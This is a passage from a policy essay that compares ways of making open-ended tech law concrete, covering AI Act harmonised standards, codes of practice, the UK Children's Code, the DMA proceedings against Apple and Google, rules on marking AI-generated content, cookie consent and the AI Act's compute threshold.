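The standard has legal effect only after step 6. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, so under the AI Act an inspector who thought the ranking tool's log was inadequate would have to prove it. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, the bookshop has to show that its measures work.

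Standards are voluntary, so a provider with an unusual system can prove compliance in some other way. The result is close to the mix of precise rules and open-ended duty that Kaplow's argument supports.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is also more demanding than the Act's wording. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. Standards that met these criteria would turn much of the Act into architectural safeguards.

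### One standard in force

According to the European Parliament's research service, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had reached step 6 by October 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (dates from Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

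EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have a quality management system for organising its development, documentation and responsibilities. These measures are mostly organisational, so the standard changes rather little in the design of AI systems, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". The maker of the ranking tool can now look up how to run its development process, but it still has no harmonised standard for the log.

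The standards closer to the software are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as under development. The draft on risk management reached public enquiry this year, and DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments on it until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

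The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. A revised request in June 2025 set a new deadline, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's research service and August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

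Part of the delay arose because the committee could not simply adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission found that the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. The Act is about risks to people, and the committee's own draft on risk management expressly excludes risks that organisations face. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed they were, what they covered and how they fitted together.

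### Speeding up the committee, then moving the deadline

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC's technical board decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry ended in approval. It also asked the committee to set up small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some of the committee's experts were concerned about this.

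If a standard skips the formal vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A consumer group could therefore point out a real flaw in the logging standard, and companies could still get the presumption of conformity by following the flawed version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

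In July 2026 legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk design requirements, citing late standards as one reason. The law did not require them to wait for standards, because the Act never made its duties conditional on them. Controllers had to comply with Article 25 of the GDPR from its first day without any standards. But without the delay, providers would have faced fines under a new and complicated law with little agreed guidance, and small companies would have found this hardest.

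The postponement sets an awkward precedent because companies that must obey the rules also help write the standards, and they have now seen that late standards can delay the rules. Nothing suggests that anyone on the committee worked slowly on purpose, but the arrangement gives these companies less reason to hurry than a fixed date would.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Waiting until then could be too late for December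 2027, since common specifications also take time to write.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties, tells the Commission to request further standards to help companies whose products fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws. These are supposed to build on the AI standards, which don't yet exist.

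### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Some choices in a standard are technical, such as how a log should record the time, but others are value judgments. The maker of the ranking tool described earlier was willing to accept a five-point gap between the shares of men and women the tool shortlisted. Whether that gap is fair is a question about equality at work, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. A common objection to using standards for AI is that committees will settle such questions and present the answers as technical specifications.

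CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went to public enquiry, avoids that mistake but creates another problem. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Legislators required the remaining risk to be acceptable and left the detail to the standards bodies, which have passed the decision back to the provider.

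The provider would have more to do than before, because it would have to adopt a policy for setting the criteria, keep a risk management file, plan its tests and try design changes before relying on warnings. An annex covers how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only "informative", so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex. If the Commission accepted the draft as it stands and an authority thought five points too many, the company could reply that it had followed an approved procedure to reach that number.

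The committee has good reason not to set a numerical limit, because a group of private experts has no mandate to decide how much discrimination Europeans should tolerate. The presumption of conformity also covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law, and judges would decide whether the gap between groups was lawful. The provider would still lack the clear advance answer that a standard was meant to supply. Only legislators or courts can properly give one.

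### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working papers, and improve the balance of interests.

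The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is limited evidence, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the membership and "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies. A headcount also does not measure how much time each person can give. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, while the consumer association ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants for its standards work on all subjects.

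Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management and risk. ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The AI Act's own Advisory Forum has both commercial and non-commercial members, who elected a co-chair from each side in November 2026, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But the forum only advises, and JTC 21 had existed for more than five years when the co-chairs were elected.

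Secrecy is harder to defend. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. Yet the Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in seeing them overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests.

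The Commission reads the 2024 ruling as covering only standards published in the Official Journal, and says it must refuse access to drafting papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Court has not settled this. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the judges took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

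European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho ended her inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a standard after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

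These checks answer much of the worry about legitimacy, at least in principle. The Commission can refuse a bad standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content, and a refusal adds delay. Because providers are waiting for a standard, the Commission will be under pressure to accept one that is merely adequate.

### A code for the largest models

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and providers of these models have a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished roughly ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A separate code covers marking AI-generated content.

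A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but it doesn't get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

The code varies a lot in precision. Some security measures are exact, such as the one that companies should store the weights of unreleased models with at least 256-bit encryption or use an alternative that achieves the same aim. For safety, the code lists examples, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse dangerous requests and giving users access in stages, and the company chooses what is appropriate. The company also defines the levels of risk it will accept, as it would under the draft standard on risk management.

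Legislators left the detail to the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, but some parts of the Code need interpreting too. Commitment 8 requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analysed this commitment by its wording, context and purpose, much as Waldman had analysed Article 25 of the GDPR, and turned the result into a checklist. The checklist should help, although it covers who is in charge, not what the model can do.

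### The Children's Code, certificates and ISO 31700

The UK gave this job to its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write a code on designing online services for children, and the ICO produced 15 standards. For example, location tracking must be off by default, and a setting that lets other users see a child's location must return to off after each session. A service needs a compelling reason to depart from these defaults, and that reason must take account of the child's best interests.

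The Children's Code sets requirements that an engineer can implement and a regulator can test. It is strict about what a service does but does not prescribe the software, so it remains neutral about technique. Courts and the ICO must take the code into account where it is relevant, but breaking it is not an offence in itself, and any legal breach is still of data protection law.

The ICO could be precise because its subject was narrow. It only had to say what "appropriate" means for services that children are likely to use, not for hospitals, banks and bookshops. The code also went before Parliament, which could have rejected it, so the ICO had a clearer mandate than a private committee. The code took effect in September 2020, more than two years after the Act, and companies then had a year to adapt. The platforms made their burst of changes to children's default settings at the end of that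 transition year.

GDPR certification has achieved much less. An accredited body or a regulator checks a company's data processing against approved criteria and issues a certificate for up to three years. The certificate creates no presumption of compliance, and the company remains fully responsible. The first EU-wide scheme, Europrivacy, won approval only in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. The bookshop could try to get its checkout certified, but the company that wrote the checkout form could not sell it with a certificate covering every shop's use of customer data, although most shops would want one.

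ISO 31700, an international standard on privacy by design for consumer products, was published in 2023. Its 30 requirements include giving consumers control of their settings and planning for what happens to data when a product reaches the end of its life. Like the GDPR, it leaves companies to choose the methods and technology for their privacy controls, so it does not make the law more specific on that point. A company can use it to organise its work, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with the GDPR.

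### When the Commission specifies the change itself

Data protection authorities seldom tell a company exactly what to build, but the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms ("gatekeepers"), expressly empowers the Commission to do so. The Act requires gatekeepers to let rivals' products work with their operating systems as effectively as the gatekeepers' own products do. If it is unclear what this means for a particular company, the Commission can open "specification proceedings" and normally has six months to decide which measures the company must take.

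The Commission did this first with Apple. An Apple Watch could do things with an iPhone that another company's watch could not. The Commission opened proceedings in September 2024, published draft measures for comment in December, and adopted two decisions in March 2025. One decision listed nine features, including notifications on smartwatches, pairing by holding devices close together, and fast wireless file transfer, and set a timetable for opening them to other manufacturers. The other covered how Apple must handle developers' requests for access to further features.

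The decision specifies functions in detail but leaves Apple to write the code. This works because Apple's own products provide a benchmark. An engineer can check whether a rival's headphones pair as easily as Apple's, but nobody has a model of perfectly "appropriate" data protection to compare a checkout form with.

Apple challenged the measures in court, arguing that they would make it hand over sensitive information such as the content of notifications. A company can also comply with a duty of equal treatment by taking a feature away from its own customers. In late 2025, according to press reports, Apple decided to stop iPhones in the EU from sharing saved Wi-Fi networks with the Apple Watch so that it would not have to offer the same function to other manufacturers.

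In January 2026 the Commission opened two similar proceedings on Google. One concerned rivals' access to the Android features that Google's own AI services, such as Gemini, use. The other concerned the search data that Google must share with competing search engines, and whether makers of AI chatbots should qualify for it. The Commission again gave itself six months to finish them.

The Commission took the same approach, more slowly, in its case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, a duty about as open-ended as Article 25. The Commission opened an investigation in February 2024. Two years later it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly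 personalised system that picks videos.

TikTok already had screen-time tools, but the Commission thought users could dismiss them too easily and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested changing the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding is not a decision, and a company can respond to it or offer commitments. Even so, other platforms with endless feeds can see from it which features the Commission regards as a problem.

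### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Precision | Who is accountable | Keeping up with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | 41 months from first request to first reference | Meant to be high; the risk draft leaves key choices to providers | Private bodies write, the Commission approves | The committee has to revise the text |
| Code for general-purpose models | About nine months to draft | Exact on some security measures, open on most safeguards | Experts write, the Commission and member states assess | Possible to update without new legislation |
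| Children's Code | Over two years, plus a year to adapt | High for default settings | The regulator writes, Parliament can reject | The regulator can propose changes |
| GDPR certification | Over four years to the first EU-wide scheme | Depends on the scheme | Certifiers decide, under criteria that regulators approve | Certificates expire after three years at most |
| Decision on one company | Six months for Apple; two years to a preliminary view on TikTok | High | The Commission decides, and the company can appeal | A new decision for each product |

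A Commission decision on a single company is the quickest way to get a precise design. It is also the easiest to challenge, because the Commission must give reasons and the company can go to court. But it takes a great deal of staff time for each product, so it is feasible for a few gatekeepers but not for the thousands of companies that will sell high-risk AI systems.

Standards can reach those companies, and the European committee should be able to settle what a log records. This is mostly a technical matter, many providers face it, and an inspector could check the result. A standard is a poor way to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because the committee lacks the authority to set a limit and providers have an interest in a lenient one. The Children's Code suggests a better arrangement for such questions, in which a regulator writes narrow rules in public and a parliament can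 reject them.

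## When does it work better for the law to name the safeguard?

The Children's Code could require location tracking to be off by default because engineers knew how to do that and the regulator could check. Without those conditions, a precise rule can make companies do something that protects nobody. The EU has set specific measures or numbers for marks on AI-generated content, consent to cookies, and the computation used to train an AI model, with mixed results.

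### Three laws on marking AI-generated content

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes two ways a company can show that a picture came from an AI system. Marking puts a signal in the file for software to detect, and disclosure gives people a visible notice.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires both machine-readable marks and visible labels, but from different companies. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers, so the labelling duty excludes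 much of what appears on social media.

Article 50(2) requires a function but does not specify the technique. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, supplies much of the missing detail. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that no single technique currently meets all the legal requirements, so the code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary. One is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The other is a watermark, a pattern of changes to the content that people cannot notice.

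The code does not name a metadata format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA, a format developed by an industry consortium, meets the code's description. A company could therefore accept that Article 50(2) is neutral and still complain that the code favours one technology. It can choose not to follow the code, but it then has to convince the authorities that its own method is adequate.

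China went further with labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the standard specifies metadata fields, including a provider code, a content identifier and the time of generation, as well as formats for marking text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. It also sets a minimum height for the letters of a visible label on an image, 5% of the picture's shorter side. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the measures cover platforms and app distributors as well as AI providers, and prohibit the malicious removal of labels.

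California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 falls between the two. It covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, but the law does not specify a file format. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

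| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of specificity | Function in the Act, techniques in a voluntary code | Parameters in a mandatory standard | Function, with a list of required information |
| AI-generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Duties on platforms | No direct duty to label under the AI Act | Check for marks and label content | Duties on large platforms from 2027 |
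| Removal of marks | Code asks signatories to preserve marks and forbid users to strip them | Malicious removal prohibited | Large platforms may not knowingly strip them, from 2027 |

### How much AI content carries a mark

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators. They found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labels in only 8%. Article 50 did not yet apply, so the study did not measure compliance, but it shows how little companies did voluntarily with existing techniques. One reason is that many customers want pictures that do not look artificial.

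The companies with the most reason to mark content are often not the ones the law covers. Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps or websites, and not to the models underneath them. A few developers supply the models for a very large number of image apps, so hundreds of apps could inherit a watermark if each developer built one into its model. Model developers may sign the code of practice, but the Act does not require them to add a mark unless they also provide a system.

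Adoption has since grown, at least as measured by signatures. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

A mark helps the public only if the platform that shows the picture reads the mark. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube do this. They used ten popular AI tools to make content that carried standard provenance signals, then uploaded it. The platforms labelled 61% of it. They also had experts examine 500 public posts on subjects such as elections and health. The deepfakes the experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them.

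These results are better than earlier ones. A smaller test published earlier in 2026, which the researchers cite, found that YouTube labelled about half of the AI content uploaded to it, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The tests used different tools, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer audit took place around the time Article 50 began to apply, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Nobody has yet measured marking with the duty fully in force. Independent figures for China, where the duty is a year older, are hard to find.

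### How easily the marks come off

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip provenance signals from a file after upload. Platforms often do this to save bandwidth and protect privacy, since metadata can reveal where someone took a photograph. But anyone who then downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on an unmarked copy.

Users can remove metadata by taking a screenshot, and can crop out a visible label. A watermark in the pixels survives a screenshot, but a user can often weaken it by having another image model redraw the picture with slight changes. Someone who runs an openly published model on their own computer may be able to delete the line of code that adds the watermark.

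Marks therefore work much better for identifying AI content from honest and careless users than from determined deceivers. A mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that it isn't. Some user studies have found that labeling some AI content makes people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, so a law that gets two thirds of deepfakes marked could make the rest more convincing.

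Text is harder still. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a watermark nudges those choices into a pattern that a detector can recognise. The detector needs enough words to tell the pattern from chance. The code's drafters discussed a minimum length with major providers and set it at 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*), or roughly 150 words, which is longer than most social media posts.

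When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, critics argued that interfering with word choice must make the writing worse. Anthropic and two of the code's co-chairs replied that watermarking has no practical effect on quality, except in very short texts. Readers cannot easily judge this or check how well the detectors work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require a shared test protocol, an independent audit, or a detector that the vendor does not control. Under the code, providers commit to testing their own marks before launch (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). They must also make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

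The weakest point in the chain, platforms removing provenance signals, is probably also the easiest to fix with a precise rule. A ban on removal needs no advance in watermarking, and an inspector can test compliance by uploading a marked file and downloading it again. The EU's Digital Services Act only lists prominent markings for deepfakes among the measures a very large platform could take. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay on a post when people share it on the same platform, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), but that recommendation covers visible labels and does not protect hidden ones.

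### Why marks suit a precise rule better than labels

Article 50(2) can apply to nearly all AI output because an invisible mark doesn't bother the viewer, even on a cartoon of a flying pig. Visible labels on everything would be a nuisance, and people would soon stop noticing them, so legislators required them only for deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as a deepfake. The Commission's guidelines exclude minor edits such as cropping and colour correction, but include changes that alter meaning, such as removing a person from a photograph. DLA Piper explains that content that defies the laws of physics is also excluded. An AI-made picture of a flying pig therefore needs no label, but one of an ordinary pig in a politician's kitchen probably does. The rules are lighter for satire and art. No file format can settle these questions, and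 software that tries to will make mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 13 platforms that say they label AI content automatically, but only two that let people appeal when the platform has wrongly labelled human work.

### How a consent rule produced cookie banners

Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get consent before they store or read information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. Although people call it the cookie law, it also covers other ways of tracking a device. It is still narrow, because it requires a particular step, asking permission, and sets no limit on tracking once the user agrees.

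Websites responded with banners, and many designed them to get users to consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined the five most common consent tools on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Only 11.8% of the sites using them met three minimum conditions: users had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting it, and no boxes could be pre-ticked. In their experiment, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

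Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) tested the cookie banners on 560 European websites in detail and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Some sites recorded consent before the user had chosen, and 27 recorded it even after the user had refused.

The cookie consent rule became more effective when regulators applied it by counting clicks. At the start of 2022, France's regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users needed one click to accept cookies and several to refuse them. Google introduced a "reject all" button that April. But regulators would have to repeat this enforcement across millions of websites, and people would still have to click on every one.

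### Moving the choice into the browser

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed instead that people set their preferences once, in the browser, which would send them to each website in a form that computers can read. Websites would have to respect the signal, and browser makers would have to provide the setting. McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR* (2025) compares this to Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that businesses covered by California's privacy law already have to honour. The proposal exempted media companies, which depend heavily on advertising.

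An earlier signal, Do Not Track, shows why the legal duty matters. The technology was simple and it worked, and browsers began to offer it around 2011. But most advertisers ignored it because no law required them to honor it, and the group working on a standard closed in 2019.

Regulators would also have far fewer suppliers to supervise under the browser proposal. A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers people use, and a regulator can test a website by sending a refusal and watching which trackers load. The drawback of this concentration is that Google makes the most popular browser and also runs the largest online advertising business, so its choices about the wording and placement of the setting would affect all its competitors.

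The member states rejected the idea for now when the Council removed Article 88b, the browser article, on 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. In September, a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics used noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) to ask for the article's return. According to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026), they want signals that bind each controller for each purpose.

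The Council's negotiating position of 21 October leaves the article out. According to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, it would instead let websites use cookies without consent for six listed purposes, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

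These rules are precise and would remove some banners. But the four-month wait after a refusal is of limited use, because a person who visits 100 websites could still face 100 banners, and the same ones again four months later. Websites also need to remember the refusal, usually with a cookie, so people who clear their cookies would probably see the banners sooner.

Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments and could still restore the browser signal. The 2009 rule continues to apply until the two sides agree.

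### A number that triggers duties

The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations determines which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. Unlike a marking or cookie rule, it does not name a safeguard.

Legislators needed a trigger like this because ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission's 2021 draft and did not fit the Act's original plan. Without a specific rule for general-purpose models, the Act would have missed the most important AI products on the market. In this case, departing from neutrality made the law more durable.

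The threshold itself has dated quickly. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, GPT-4 and probably Google's newly announced Gemini Ultra were the only known models above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. It had also estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a developer that used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would use 64 times as many (4 × 4 × 4) in 2026, or about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which is roughly 300 times the threshold.

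The cost of reaching the threshold has also fallen. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. A rule meant for a few of the most advanced models will increasingly cover ordinary ones.

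The threshold can also miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. V3 performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. Newer models also gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, but the threshold counts only the computation used to build the model.

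Legislators expected some of this, so they made the threshold a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or reach justify it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In 2025, California set its threshold for the most advanced models ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and told a state agency to recommend updates every year.

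The EU threshold is therefore a poor measure of risk but a reasonable first filter. A developer can estimate its total training compute before training starts, so the developer and the regulator know early which companies need attention. The threshold would be a much worse rule if crossing it directly required something expensive, such as retraining, because a company wrongly included would pay for work it didn't need, and wrongly leaving one out would endanger the public.

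### What favours naming the safeguard

Five conditions help to explain these results.

| Condition | Marks on AI content | Browser signal for cookies | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique is mature | Partly; watermarks fail on short text | Yes; California already relies on one | Yes for counting, less so for predicting risk |
| An outsider can test it | Only with the vendor's detector | Yes, by refusing and watching what loads | Mostly from the developer's records |
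| Few companies supply it | Few for models, many for apps | Yes for browsers | Yes, though the number is growing |
| The harm is similar everywhere | Yes for marks, no for visible labels | Mostly | No |
| Officials can amend it quickly | Yes for the code | No | Yes |

Testability seems the most important of these conditions, because a company can ignore even a perfect technique if nobody can tell. Early cookie banners are the best example. The law clearly required consent first, but users could not see that a site had recorded a yes when they clicked no.

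Testing is more practical when there are few suppliers. A regulator can examine five browsers thoroughly but not five million websites. This is a reason to require model developers, as well as the makers of apps built with their models, to mark AI content, and to require the largest platforms to preserve the marks.

Naming an immature technique in a rule is less of a problem if officials can update the rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* asks for two layers of marking because neither is good enough alone, and says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. If someone invents a better watermark, officials can add it to the code without changing Article 50(2). The same arrangement would have worked for the Finnish school's passwords. The law could have required secure storage, and a regulator could have kept a list of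 accepted algorithms and updated it once researchers had broken MD5.

Amending the law quickly does not help when the harm depends on context. A committee could revise its definition of a deepfake every month and still need a person to decide whether a particular picture is satire. The recruitment tool's five-point gap between men and women also has to be judged in context. In such cases, legislators do better to specify a function, such as a way for people to appeal, and leave the judgement to someone who can hear the facts.

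*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes China as the only country that has legislated for each generation of AI as it arrived, through administrative provisions rather than statutes. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023, on generative AI in August 2023, and on labelling in 2025. This speed has a political drawback, because the duties also serve the state's control of content and individuals have little recourse against it. For example, a hidden field that identifies the company behind every picture is a useful safeguard against fraud but could also help a censor.

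EU legislators have had the opposite problem, an old rule they failed to replace. The Commission proposed a replacement for the cookie law in January 2017 and gave up on it in 2025, so the 2009 rule is still in force. Delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of a law, are a reasonable compromise, since they can take months instead of years and Parliament can still block them. Legislators who want to name a technique or a number could put it in an annex that the Commission can amend this way, and give it an expiry date so that someone has to defend the choice again before it becomes obsolete, as MD5 did.
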